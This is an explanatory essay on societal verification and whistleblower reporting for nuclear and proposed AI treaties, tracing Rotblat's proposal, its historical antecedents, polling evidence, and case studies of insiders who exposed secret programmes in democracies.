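# Societal Verification and Whistleblower Reporting across Political Regimes

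## What do societal verification and whistleblowing mean?

Societal verification is a way of checking that a state keeps a treaty by using reports from the state's own citizens and employees, rather than inspectors, sensors and satellites. The physicist Joseph Rotblat championed the idea in the early 1990s, proposing that every citizen have a legal right and duty to report to an international authority any violation of a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. A whistleblower is an insider who deliberately reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Researchers who design international agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have recently taken up both ideas. Such an agreement would have to catch covert programmes, in which companies or governments carry on banned work in secret, and the people doing that work are the most likely to know about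 it.

### What verifying a treaty involves

Verifying an agreement means checking that all parties follow its rules. This matters because a party that restrains itself is worst off when the others do not. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. Verification is separate from enforcement. The verifier establishes what the inspected state has done, and governments then decide on penalties, if any.

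Nuclear treaties offer the most developed model of verification. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the checks work. Each government first declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, count and weigh containers, measure radiation, take samples for laboratory analysis, and install cameras and tamper-indicating seals. They typically return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon, and also visit at random times. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion.

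Even a false declaration is useful, because the government has to tell a detailed lie and keep it consistent. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. The shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and the IAEA included the discrepancy in a report concluding that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

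Inspecting declared sites does little to reveal sites that a government has not declared. Iraq had accepted inspections and still came close to a nuclear weapon in the early 1990s, using secret facilities. A timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021) dates their discovery to 1991. In 1995 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that the agency should check that states' declarations are complete as well as correct. Many states have since signed an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors visit nearly any location in the country, with some qualifications.

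Inspectors with that power still need to know where to go. Baker finds that the IAEA has no comprehensive process of its own for discovering secret facilities, and that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable. The 2024 figures in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* give a sense of the difficulty. Of the 137 states with the stronger arrangements in force, the IAEA could conclude for 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed.

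The undeclared part deserves more attention than its place at the end of the process suggests. Baker and colleagues reason that a state bent on cheating will choose whichever method is least likely to get it caught. If $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the chances of detecting each possible method, the chance that the whole system catches a careful cheat is roughly

$$P \approx \min(p_1, \dots, p_n).$$

Suppose inspectors would catch a diversion from a declared plant 90% of the time but would find a hidden plant only 30% of the time (the second number is invented for illustration). A government that wanted to cheat would build the hidden plant, so the treaty as a whole gives about 30% assurance, however good the cameras are at the declared plant. This estimate is approximate because a hidden plant may cost so much that a government would rather risk diverting material from the declared one, and because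 several small violations can add up to a large one.

### Technological and societal verification

Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, contrasts societal verification with technological verification, which relies on teams of specialists and uses physical inspection, instruments, ground surveillance and aerial reconnaissance. Some of this work can be done from far away. For nuclear test bans, an international network of about 300 sensor stations monitors for the acoustic waves of an explosion and samples the air for its particles. On-site checks are harder for governments to accept. The Soviet Union, fearing espionage, rejected inspections in the first US–Soviet agreements on nuclear arms, so each side had to rely on satellites and other means it could operate from a distance.

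Rotblat defined societal verification as monitoring by any non-technological means. This included activities that would not now be called whistleblowing, such as scientists keeping a register of colleagues and noticing who has changed jobs or stopped publishing. Its core is people reporting violations they learn of in their own country. He wanted this to supplement instruments, since they will always miss something and a handful of hidden nuclear weapons could be enough for blackmail.

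The literature on AI uses a related term, personnel-based verification, for methods that depend on what people know. Baker and colleagues divide it into whistleblower programmes, where employees disclose deliberately; interviews, where they may reveal something unintentionally; and the work of intelligence agencies. All three rely on the difficulty of getting a large group to collude without anyone talking. They need no new technology and could start at short notice. But Baker and colleagues concede that nobody knows how reliable they are, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

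An intelligence service can recruit a source without asking the government concerned, but a strong whistleblower programme needs that government's help, such as permission for employees to meet foreign inspectors regularly and in person. A government planning to cheat would rather refuse, but it might agree anyway because other parties could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt.

### Four routes by which insider knowledge gets out

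An insider who knows about a covert programme and wants to act on that knowledge has roughly four options. They differ in who ends up with the information, whether they are legal, and what the insider risks losing.

The mildest is an *internal complaint*, in which the employee tells a manager, a compliance office or an in-house hotline. The information stays within the organisation, so the complaint is normally legal even when the subject is secret, but it does not reach the treaty's verifier. The usual risk is to the employee's career. Baker and colleagues cite 2024 reporting that leading AI companies had suppressed whistleblowers. An internal complaint can work when the people at the top do not know about the violation or would stop it if they did. It is close to useless when they ordered the violation, and it shows them who objects.

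A *protected report* goes to an official body with legal authority to receive it, such as a regulator, an inspector general, a parliamentary committee or, under some proposed treaties, an international agency. It is legal if the insider follows the law's terms, which usually specify who may receive the report and what kinds of wrongdoing it may cover. Insiders who misjudge the terms can lose their protection, and employers sometimes retaliate despite the law. The recipient is especially important for treaties, because an official may be free to tell a domestic regulator something that it would be a crime to tell a foreign inspector. Rotblat's proposal would have addressed this by writing the right to inform an international authority into each country's own law. For AI agreements, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds asylum guarantees and reporting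 channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, which suggests that its plan relies little on domestic protection alone.

A *leak* is an unauthorised disclosure of secret information, usually to the press or the public. Everyone receives it, including rival governments. Disclosing state secrets this way is generally a crime, and disclosing a company's confidential information is often a breach of contract, so the leaker risks anything from a lawsuit to a long prison sentence. A leak has one great advantage over a report to officials: no official can quietly shelve it. The drawback is that it can expose much more than the violation, such as weapon designs or the names of colleagues. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues want whistleblower programmes for AI to be non-public and narrow, so that an employee can reveal a breach of the rules without giving away a company's models.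 (They use "leak" in a wider sense, for any unauthorised access to sensitive information, theft included.)

The last route is *defection or recruitment*, in which a foreign government receives the information. A defector leaves the country and tells that government what he or she knows, while a recruited agent stays in place and keeps supplying material. The home state will usually treat either as espionage or treason, whatever its political system, and the penalties are the heaviest of the four. A defector who gets out safely may leave relatives behind in danger. What the foreign service learns often stays secret, because publishing it could endanger the source. Documents that a national intelligence agency does share might be fake, as Baker notes. This is one reason treaties provide for inspections of suspect sites, where an international team can confirm a tip in a way that other governments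 will believe.

Only some of the routes by which insider information gets out involve whistleblowers. Someone who leaks evidence of a treaty violation out of conscience is a whistleblower, but someone who sells missile blueprints to a foreign intelligence service is not. Insiders can also reveal information unintentionally, through a careless remark, an intercepted call or an inconsistent answer in an interview. Baker lists "loose-lipped accomplices" alongside whistleblowers and spies as human sources in nuclear verification.

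### Open and closed states

How usable these routes are depends heavily on the country. An open state has a free press, independent courts and freedom to leave, while a closed state lacks them and punishes disclosure severely. A free press gives leakers an outlet, independent courts let people who make protected reports rely on that protection, and people who can travel abroad with their whole family can defect much more easily. States can be more or less open, and conditions can vary within one country. For example, an engineer at a commercial software firm and an engineer with a security clearance may face very different laws.

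Open states also restrict what their insiders can reveal. Britain has its Official Secrets Acts and the United States its Espionage Act. Rotblat named Andrei Sakharov, Mordechai Vanunu and the Rosenbergs as examples of people whom states had punished for putting conscience above national law. The Soviet Union sent Sakharov, a dissident physicist, into internal exile, but the other two cases come from democracies. Israel imprisoned Vanunu, a technician who had told a British newspaper about the country's nuclear weapons work, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. These acts were quite different, and the Rosenbergs were not reporting a violation of anything, but the cases show that democracies also punish people for revealing secrets. Open and closed states differ more in how much they treat as secret, how harsh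 and certain the punishment is, and whether the accused gets a fair trial than in whether they have secrecy laws.

Rotblat said the general view was that citizen's reporting would probably fail in non-democratic countries, but he thought this view deserved closer examination and expected some scientists there to speak up anyway.

### Why the problem arises for AI

Proposals for AI agreements mostly start from hardware, because training the most capable AI systems takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from thousands of specialised chips running for months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than other ingredients of AI: it is detectable, its owners can exclude others from using it, it is quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. According to Scher, Abecassis and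 colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML alone makes the lithography machines that this requires. Inspectors could therefore count chips at the source and follow them to data centres, much as the IAEA follows uranium. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. But smuggled chips are harder to notice than smuggled nuclear material because they give off no radiation, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of such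 a regime to fail as dangerous systems come to need fewer of them. Whistleblowers are among the remaining ways of finding those chips.

AI agreements therefore have the same gap as nuclear ones, and insiders are one way to fill it. The United States and China would lead the agreement that Scher and colleagues draft, and they expect every party to want assurance that the others are not running secret projects. An American engineer who came across such a project could approach a lawyer, a reporter or a congressional committee, at some personal risk. A Chinese engineer would have fewer options and risk heavier penalties. This difference may make the agreement lopsided, because the open state's violations would come out while the closed state's stayed hidden, and the open state would be foolish to sign without some compensation. Or the difference may matter little, because an open state that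 means to comply loses nothing when its insiders talk, and it can learn enough about the other side from chip inspections, intelligence services and defectors. The answer depends largely on how often insiders in either kind of state have exposed secret programmes, and how much a verifier can find out without them.

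## What did Rotblat propose, and what became of it?

Rotblat was reviving an idea almost fifty years old. The Americans who developed it between 1946 and 1961 wanted citizens to help check compliance with disarmament treaties, and some of them already suspected that this would work far better in the United States than in the Soviet Union.

### The idea before Rotblat

In his 1946 essay *Can We Avert an Arms Race by an Inspection System?*, Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed a role for civil society in checking nuclear treaties, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023). In the late 1950s, Lewis Bohn, who wrote for the RAND Corporation, and Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University, independently proposed that individuals report violations of arms agreements,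 according to Portnoy's *Arms Control Procedure*.

Bohn called the method "knowledge detection". He wanted inspectors to look for what people knew, rather than use instruments to pick up physical traces such as radiation or seismic waves. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes the same approach as seeking violations in people rather than in places. Part of the attraction was that it could be applied very widely, because any violation leaves somebody who knows about it, whereas a radiation detector is no use for finding a missile factory. Bohn also wanted the treaty to require every government to outlaw hiding violations from the control agency. Failing to publicise this law would itself be a major violation.

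Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, used a rough calculation to argue that such secrets should be hard to keep. He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger land areas, and that each one took about 400,000 hours of labour. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 40,000 to 80,000 years of work, spread over almost every skilled trade, and one person who talked could expose the project. He proposed "inspection by the people", in which the treaty would oblige citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate. The inspectorate would get radio and television time to explain what to look for, and its inspectors would post letters to themselves from all over the country to check whether anyone was tampering with the mail.

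Melman asked three teams to plan ways of evading his own inspection system. They found secret production very difficult, but one team thought a government could hide finished weapons while the treaty was still coming into force, and Melman agreed. The same team described weapons that as few as six men could operate. His calculation therefore applies much more to building a new arsenal than to hiding part of an existing one. He also thought a government that ruled by terror might compel silence even from people who resented the work. He wrote that inspectors in the Soviet sphere would have to work almost entirely without the public's help unless conditions there changed.

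Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, put the idea into legal form in *World Peace through World Law*. Their revised United Nations Charter required anyone with information about a violation to report it immediately to a UN inspection service, provided for rewards and asylum, and forbade states to penalise people who reported.

On 5 October 1960, Szilard and Nikita Khrushchev discussed whether the Soviet Union would create conditions in which Americans could rely on Soviet citizens, especially scientists and engineers, to report violations. In *On Disarmament*, Szilard (1961) wrote that he had come to believe the Soviet government would seriously consider it. He was hopeful that it would be able to create such conditions, but had reached no final view. He thought an American president could go on television and ask citizens to report any over-zealous agency that was breaking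 the treaty without his knowledge. A Soviet leader who gave the same speech would puzzle his audience, he thought, because people would find it hard to believe that any agency had acted against the government's orders.

Szilard also saw that people asked to look for bombs that do not exist will soon stop looking, so he suggested a game. The US government would appoint committees of three to seven people, each of which would hide a real bomb or rocket and could lie, cheat and threaten to keep it hidden. Members would receive a yearly bonus equal to their salary until someone found it. For each weapon, the government would give the international commission a sealed, numbered envelope describing how it was hidden, mixed in with similar envelopes holding blank sheets. When a citizen reported a bomb, the government would have to name the envelope that covered it. Other countries could estimate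 how long a hidden bomb usually stayed hidden by opening perhaps fifty envelopes at random from time to time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 envelopes remain sealed and that 10 of the 50 opened describe a hidden bomb. About 200 bombs would then still be hidden. If citizens found 100 in the past year, and the committees hid no new ones, citizens are finding about a third of the hidden bombs each year. Szilard argued that a government could do no better at hiding bombs outside the game. The weak point in this argument is that someone who finds a bomb in the game collects a reward from a grateful government, while someone who finds one outside the game has caught that government cheating.

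Interest faded later in the 1960s. Al-Sayed and colleagues attribute this first to American worries about spying and then to surveillance aircraft and satellites, which let governments monitor each other without citizens' help.

### Rotblat's argument

The collapse of the Soviet Union made complete nuclear disarmament look possible again. Rotblat named the old proposal "societal verification" in a 1992 article and set out the full argument in his chapter the following year.

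Rotblat judged that technical checks were already good enough for a treaty that cut nuclear arsenals to a few per cent of their size at the time. He noted that governments generally accept checks that are 90–95% effective for non-nuclear weapons. If nuclear weapons were abolished, however, a failure rate of 5 or 10% would be intolerable. Ten hidden warheads change little when two rivals have a thousand each, but they would give a state great power over a world that had no others.

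He wanted citizens to catch some of what technical checks missed. If technical checks detect a violation with probability $t$, and citizens independently report it with probability $s$, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

$$1-(1-t)(1-s).$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$, the combined chance is 95%. Reaching 99% would require $s = 0.9$, which is a lot to expect of citizens. Rotblat gave no figure for $s$. The formula probably overstates the combined chance, because it assumes that the two chances are independent. A small cache of old warheads, for example, is hard for sensors to find, and very few people need to know about it.

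Rotblat proposed a clause in the treaty itself that would require every member country to make citizens' reporting a right and a duty under its own law. An engineer who told a foreign inspector about a hidden warhead plant, which would now be something close to treason, would then be obeying the law. Rotblat conceded that a treaty dictating national laws infringes sovereignty, but he replied that every treaty does so to some extent, and that Britain's parliament had already accepted the precedence of European Community law. He suggested putting such a clause in every new treaty to test whether governments would accept it. In his short pamphlet *A Nuclear Weapon Free World*, he added that national laws should guarantee protection for whistleblowing.

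Rotblat expected societal verification to work better for nuclear weapons than for others, for two reasons. First, hiding an arsenal or preparing to make one takes many specialists and complex facilities, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. Second, people who believed a nuclear war could end civilisation would do their utmost to prevent one. The first reason applies more to making weapons than to hiding them, as Melman's evasion team had already pointed out.

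Besides keeping the register of colleagues' moves and publications, scientists' organisations would also look out for new university projects with no proper justification, recruitment of more young engineers than a project's declared purpose needed, and bulk orders of certain equipment. Rotblat thought this would become easier once weapons laboratories such as Livermore in California and Chelyabinsk in Russia had closed or converted to civilian work. Secrecy in research would then have no legitimate excuse, so a physicist who dropped out of sight would stand out. This seems right for a fully disarmed world, but it helps much less under an agreement that leaves states with other military secrets, since a scientist may then disappear into legal work.

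Rotblat admitted that reporting on one's own country "carries with it the taint of disloyalty". He thought the stigma would disappear once national and international law approved of reporting, but that getting people to report of their own accord would still take a considerable educational effort. He described people as loyal to family, community, profession and nation, with loyalty to the larger group taking precedence because it offers more security. Because nuclear weapons threatened everyone, he argued, people should be loyal to mankind as well as to their country. He thought scientists had come furthest in developing this wider loyalty, since their work already crossed borders.

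### Would people report?

Rotblat's evidence that enough people would report was a 1958 poll that William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia, designed for Melman's book. That March, George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates interviewed people in five countries, and the newspaper Yomiuri did the same in Japan. The interviewers asked whether people favoured a worldwide organisation that would inspect every country to make sure that none made nuclear bombs or missiles. They then asked whether it should be each person's duty to report secret attempts to make them, and whether the respondent would personally report someone making them in secret. The table gives the percentages who answered favourably.

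| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70 | 73 | 80 |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72 | 54 | 50 |
| France | 287 | 85 | 74 | 63 |
| West Germany | 282 | 92 | 86 | 73 |
| India | 250 | 78 | 71 | 63 |
| Japan | 200 | 91 | 80 | 83 |

Rotblat called the support for a duty to report decisive in all six countries, which is generous to the British figure. He drew special attention to scientists and engineers, of whom 84% said they would report, against 69% of everyone else. These are the people most likely to recognise a secret weapons project, so the difference matters, but it rests on 51 scientists and engineers. The margin of error on the 84% is about ten points either way. Chance alone probably does not explain the gap. Evan pooled the 51 across all six countries, however, and if most of them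 were American, much of the gap could reflect the fact that Americans of every occupation were unusually willing. (Rotblat also wrote that men and women answered alike. That holds for the United States and Britain, but in India 69% of men and 44% of women said they would report.)

Evan had expected support to fall from each question to the next as the personal cost rose. It generally did, but in the United States it went up. The Americans' comments suggested that many opposed the inspection body because they distrusted the Russians, but would report violations because they believed one ought to obey the law. Evan also surveyed a group of American Legion members, chosen as a patriotic contrast to a group of disarmament-minded scientists, and 59% of the Legionnaires said they would report violations. He concluded that many people were falling back on familiar ideas such as peace or legal duty.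 This is fairly encouraging for Rotblat's treaty clause, and suggests that a new loyalty to mankind may be less necessary than Rotblat thought.

The poll is much weaker as evidence of what people would do. Evan noted that opinions on unfamiliar, hypothetical questions are usually weakly held, and so predict behaviour poorly. Melman expected fewer people to act than said they would, though he thought even half of them would be a massive source of support. The wording also made it easier to say yes. Respondents imagined reporting "someone" in their country, which could easily mean a criminal gang. An insider in a real covert programme would be reporting an employer or a government, and risking their career and perhaps prison.

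All six countries were democracies. Evan left out the Soviet Union and its allies mainly because pollsters could not get access to people there. Melman doubted that a poll there would have meant much, since people who fear reprisals for dissent may not say what they think. Rotblat wanted someone to repeat the survey in the former Soviet countries and in states that hoped to acquire nuclear weapons.

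### The objection from Iraq

Rotblat took Saddam Hussein's Iraq as his hard case and asked why any Iraqi would report a bomb project. He answered that the question assumed the world of 1993, whereas he was describing one in which the great majority of states had signed a disarmament treaty with a reporting clause. Iraq could then refuse to sign, but other states would take a refusal as a declaration that it wanted nuclear weapons, and would impose sanctions and strict import controls. Or it could sign and accept the whole safeguards regime, including monitoring offices inside the country, which would make it easier for Iraqis to report.

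Iraq's record is a partial test of the second option, since it ran a secret nuclear programme while accepting inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The case does not refute Rotblat, because that treaty contained no reporting clause, but it shows that such a government may sign a treaty and cheat if it expects to get away with it.

A simple comparison shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose a government that intends to cheat faces a certain cost $S$ from sanctions if it refuses to sign. If it signs, it faces a penalty $L$ only if somebody exposes it, which happens with probability $q$. Considering these costs alone, it does better by signing whenever

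$$qL < S.$$

In a country where people are too frightened to report, $q$ is small, and a government that plans to cheat risks little by signing. The choice Rotblat offers Iraq would therefore expose a cheat only if reporting already worked there to some extent, which is what he was trying to show. His proposal depends on whether the monitoring offices would raise $q$. Rotblat did not explain how an Iraqi engineer could visit one without the security police noticing, or what use a legal right to report would be in a country whose courts would not enforce it.

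North Korea came closer to the first option. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and despite years of sanctions it had enough material for perhaps ten weapons by 2017, according to *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser 2017). The comparison is imperfect because Rotblat envisioned a coalition of nearly all states enforcing strict controls from the start, but it suggests that identifying a suspect is easier than stopping one.

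Rotblat expected reporting to work better in open democracies than elsewhere. He thought monitoring by scientists in democracies could ensure that no secret activity went unnoticed, a claim that seems too strong. In other countries, he said, inspectors would need to be much more vigilant, and he relied on many scientists having a social conscience, particularly once reporting was a legal duty.

### Hoaxes and anonymous reports

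Rotblat worried that if anyone could accuse a government, a flood of false alarms could overwhelm the authority or even cause international crises, and that a government planning to cheat might send false reports deliberately to discredit the system. He compared the problem to hoax calls about bombs on aircraft, which societies had learned to live with. He proposed disregarding all anonymous reports, investigating the good faith of anyone who made a report before taking any action, and possibly punishing people who knowingly gave false information. He was also wary of financial rewards because they might encourage false reports, and said the whole problem needed more study.

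The rule against anonymous reports would hurt the insiders Rotblat most needed. A British engineer could give her name and hope the law would protect her. An engineer in a police state could be killed for giving a name to an office that the government might have infiltrated, so it would be sensible to send nothing, or an anonymous note that the authority would ignore. It would be better to treat an unsigned report as a weak lead and check any details that inspectors can verify, such as a building's address. Rotblat's penalty for false reports carries a similar risk, since a government that controls the courts could use it against people who told the truth. He did not say who would decide that a report was false.

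### What became of the reporting clause

Campaigners continued to promote the proposal through the 1990s. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and physicians drafted a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which would oblige individuals to report violations and entitle them to protection if they did. The draft did not bind any government. Dieter Deiseroth, a German judge, wrote about societal verification and the legal position of whistleblowers in the *Verification Yearbook 2000*.

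The best opportunity to adopt Rotblat's proposal came in 2017, when states negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the UN. A UN working group that helped prepare the talks had included citizen reporting among possible verification measures. Mian and colleagues then urged negotiators to include what they called a Rotblat clause, requiring states to pass laws that would oblige all citizens to report prohibited activities and protect those who did. They argued that this would be especially valuable for exposing research and development. Mian, Glaser and Al-Sayed later reported that the negotiators did not agree to the clause.

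The clause's immediate effect would have been small. Of the 130 states that took part, only seven lacked a full safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency in force, and the nine states that have nuclear weapons had not committed to joining. The clause would have protected whistleblowers mainly in countries that had no nuclear weapons programme to expose. But it would have given lawyers and negotiators a working example, and there is still no record of how such a clause works in practice.

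### From insiders to outside observers

While the legal proposal stalled, the term came to cover other activities. Rose Gottemoeller, then the acting US under secretary of state for arms control, revived it in a lecture in Rotblat's memory. In *New Partnerships for Combating the Threat of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Gottemoeller (2012) suggested that a government could invite its citizens to help prove its compliance, using their phones to show that it was not hiding missiles in the woods. Because tablets contain motion sensors, a large network of them might detect the tremor from an illegal nuclear test. Her main evidence that crowds can find things was a 2009 contest run by a US defence research agency, in which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used social networks to locate ten red weather balloons across the United States in under nine hours.

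The balloons are a poor model for a covert programme because the organisers put them in plain view and nobody was trying to stop the public from reporting them. Gottemoeller acknowledged that caves and underground sites might defeat such a challenge, that governments might manipulate it, and that its reach would depend on how free citizens were. Unlike Rotblat's citizens, hers contribute what their phones record, usually at their government's invitation, and don't have to betray secrets.

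Bansak (2012), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called this combination of phones, social media and older reporting schemes "social verification". He distinguished it from private institutes' analysis of satellite photographs of foreign nuclear sites. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research organisation, also devoted much of its 2014 study *Redefining Societal Verification* to publicly available data.

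In practice the private institutes have grown the most. Al-Sayed and colleagues trace their work to the 1980s, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, began compiling public information on nuclear arsenals. In the early 1990s companies started selling pictures from American and Russian spy satellites, and in 1995 the US government released its own archive of older pictures. False American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in the early 2000s gave independent analysts another reason to check what governments said. This work, called open-source intelligence, spread without the legal changes Rotblat wanted, since an analyst in California can buy a photograph of a foreign reactor without breaking a law or risking a job.

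Rotblat wanted citizens to hold their own government to a treaty, but most open-source analysts live in the United States or Western Europe and study other countries. Al-Sayed and colleagues say that these analysts tend to concentrate on places that already worry the American government and its allies. A tip or an official concern leads analysts to a site, their findings reach the press, and the publicity prompts more suspicion of the same country. Al-Sayed and colleagues fear that societal verification may increase mistrust between states if it loses its original purpose.

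The change has an advantage in closed states, because satellites don't depend on insiders who risk arrest. But satellites can show only what is above ground and large enough to photograph. The early stages of a weapons project may consist of computer models and small experiments inside ordinary buildings, and Mian and colleagues most wanted insiders to report this research and development.

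## Have insiders exposed secret national-security programmes in democracies?

Insiders in democracies have exposed secret programmes several times, mostly through the press and usually years after the programmes began. Five cases are well documented. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a nuclear technician, described Israel's weapons plant to a British newspaper. In 2004 Thomas Tamm, a US Justice Department lawyer, told the New York Times about wiretapping without court warrants. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, gave journalists many of its documents. An Australian intelligence officer known only as Witness K helped Timor-Leste show that Australia had bugged the Timorese cabinet room, and Australia raided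 the officer's home in 2013.

| Secret | Began | Became public | People with official access |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of Vietnam policy | 1967 | 1971 | About three dozen authors, plus readers of some 15 copies |
| Israeli weapons plant | Late 1950s | 1986 | About 150 workers in the underground section |
| US warrantless wiretapping | October 2001 | December 2005 | Over 500 by June 2002; 3,033 by January 2007 |
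| US bulk collection of phone records | Autumn 2001 | June 2013 | Some of the same 3,033, and later staff |
| Bugging of Timor-Leste's cabinet | 2004 | 2013 | A team of unpublished size |

These counts are rough, and they leave out people who worked out that something was going on without official access, as Tamm did.

### Vanunu and Israel's bomb

Vanunu's disclosure is the closest to what a treaty inspector would want to hear. He worked at the Dimona nuclear centre in the Negev desert. He began studying at Ben Gurion University in 1979, became politically active there and came to oppose the centre. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Whatever happened to Israeli 'atomic spy' Vanunu?*, he smuggled a camera into the centre before he left. There is no sign that he complained internally first, and it is hard to see who would have listened, since the government had ordered the work.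 He travelled to Australia, where Peter Hounam of the Sunday Times came to interview him. Hounam's *Mordechai Vanunu* describes him as a first-hand witness to the making of bomb cores and of materials for fusion weapons. According to The Irish Times's *Israel bars Vanunu from leaving for year*, analysts concluded from his account that Israel had produced more than 100 warheads.

Israeli agents lured Mordechai Vanunu from London to Rome and abducted him on 30 September 1986, days before his story about Israel's nuclear programme appeared. A court sentenced him to 18 years after a secret trial, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004 he has not been allowed to leave Israel. Amnesty International (2014) reports that he was also banned from going within 500 metres of a border, port or airport, and needed permission to contact foreigners. He went back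 to prison for three months in 2010 for breaking these restrictions. The most recent renewal of the restrictions mentioned in The Online Citizen's *The man who told the truth the world already knew* (2026) was in July 2024.

Israel's nuclear weapons programme continued after Vanunu's disclosure, and the government still neither confirms nor denies having such weapons. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu was not reporting a violation and had no inspectorate to report to. He told the public how large the arsenal was, but American intelligence had known about the reactor since about 1960 and had long believed that Israel had the bomb.

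### Ellsberg and the senators

Ellsberg spent about sixteen months trying to get Congress to act before he went to a newspaper. He had helped write the 7,000-page study. According to the chronology *The Daniel Ellsberg (Pentagon Papers) Trial*, he began photocopying it in October 1969 and the next month gave part of it to William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

*Pentagon Papers*, a chapter of Ellsberg's memoirs, recalls why his attempt to release the study through the Senate failed. Fulbright asked the defence secretary for the study several times and talked of a subpoena, but he also asked whether it wasn't "only history". One of his aides worried that if Fulbright published classified papers on his own authority, the government might stop sharing secrets with the Senate. Senator George McGovern, who was running for president, agreed to read the study aloud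 on the Senate floor, where the Constitution protects members from being questioned about what they say, but he changed his mind a week later.

Both senators opposed the war, and McGovern ran little legal risk, but they had their own reasons for holding back. This is a problem for any scheme that depends on an official recipient, because an insider can follow the rules and the recipient may still do nothing.

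The New York Times began publishing on 13 June 1971. When courts temporarily stopped the Times and then the Washington Post, Ellsberg supplied other papers, nineteen in all by his count, until the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers on 30 June. Prosecutors charged him with theft and espionage. The judge dismissed the case in May 1973 because of government misconduct, including a burglary of Ellsberg's psychiatrist's office by men working for the White House. No court decided whether the leak was a crime, and a more careful government might well have put him in prison. The effect on the war is difficult to judge. The study ended in 1968, so it showed that earlier governments had misled the public but did not expose a current operation that could be shut down.

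### From wiretapping to Snowden

The American wiretapping programme has the best record of who knew about it. On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept communications between the United States and other countries without court warrants, and to collect phone and internet records in bulk. Much of the detail comes from the NSA's *ST-09-0002 Working Draft* (2009), an internal history by the agency's inspector general that Snowden leaked. The NSA gave more than 190 people access to the programme in the first thirty days. Of the 3,033 people who had been given access by January 2007, 1,936 worked for the NSA, 467 for the FBI and 60 in Congress.

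*The Fed Who Blew the Whistle* (Isikoff, 2008) tells Thomas Tamm's story mainly from his side. In 2003 Tamm joined the Justice Department office that prepared wiretap requests for a secret surveillance court, where he noticed that some requests went only to the chief judge. His supervisors told him to drop the subject, and a senior colleague said she assumed the activity was illegal. He asked a friend on the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee to find out whether Congress knew, but she would not discuss it. In the spring of 2004 he called the New York Times from a pay phone in a subway station.

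The paper published the story eighteen months later. It had spoken to nearly a dozen people and had held the story for about a year after the White House objected. A protected report could have gone through the formal channels several times in that period. Government Executive's *The Story of the Wiretap Whistleblower* (2008) faulted Tamm for not using those channels, and he had only asked around informally. But it is doubtful that they would have helped him, given how the law treats classified information.

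More senior officials had already achieved more by objecting internally. In March 2004 the deputy attorney general, James Comey, refused to approve part of the programme, and he, the head of the FBI and others threatened to resign. Bush stopped the bulk collection of internet records within weeks. But in July the surveillance court approved nearly the same collection, with some limits on which data links the NSA could use and who could see the results.

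The Times story had a similar effect on the rest of the programme. One phone company became nervous and asked for a court order requiring it to hand over its records, and the order was issued in May 2006. By January 2007 every part of the programme was running under court orders. The order covering foreign targets cut the number of phone numbers and email addresses under surveillance from 11,000 to 3,000, and the NSA draft calls the order operationally unsustainable. Congress replaced it with laws passed in 2007 and 2008. Exposure therefore gave the programme a legal basis and more oversight, but most of the surveillance continued.

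Tamm faced legal consequences for years after his disclosure. Eighteen armed FBI agents raided his house in 2007, according to The Intercept (2016), and he did not learn until 2011 that the government would not prosecute him. The D.C. Court of Appeals (2016) then approved discipline against him for revealing the confidences of his client, the government, and he accepted a public censure.

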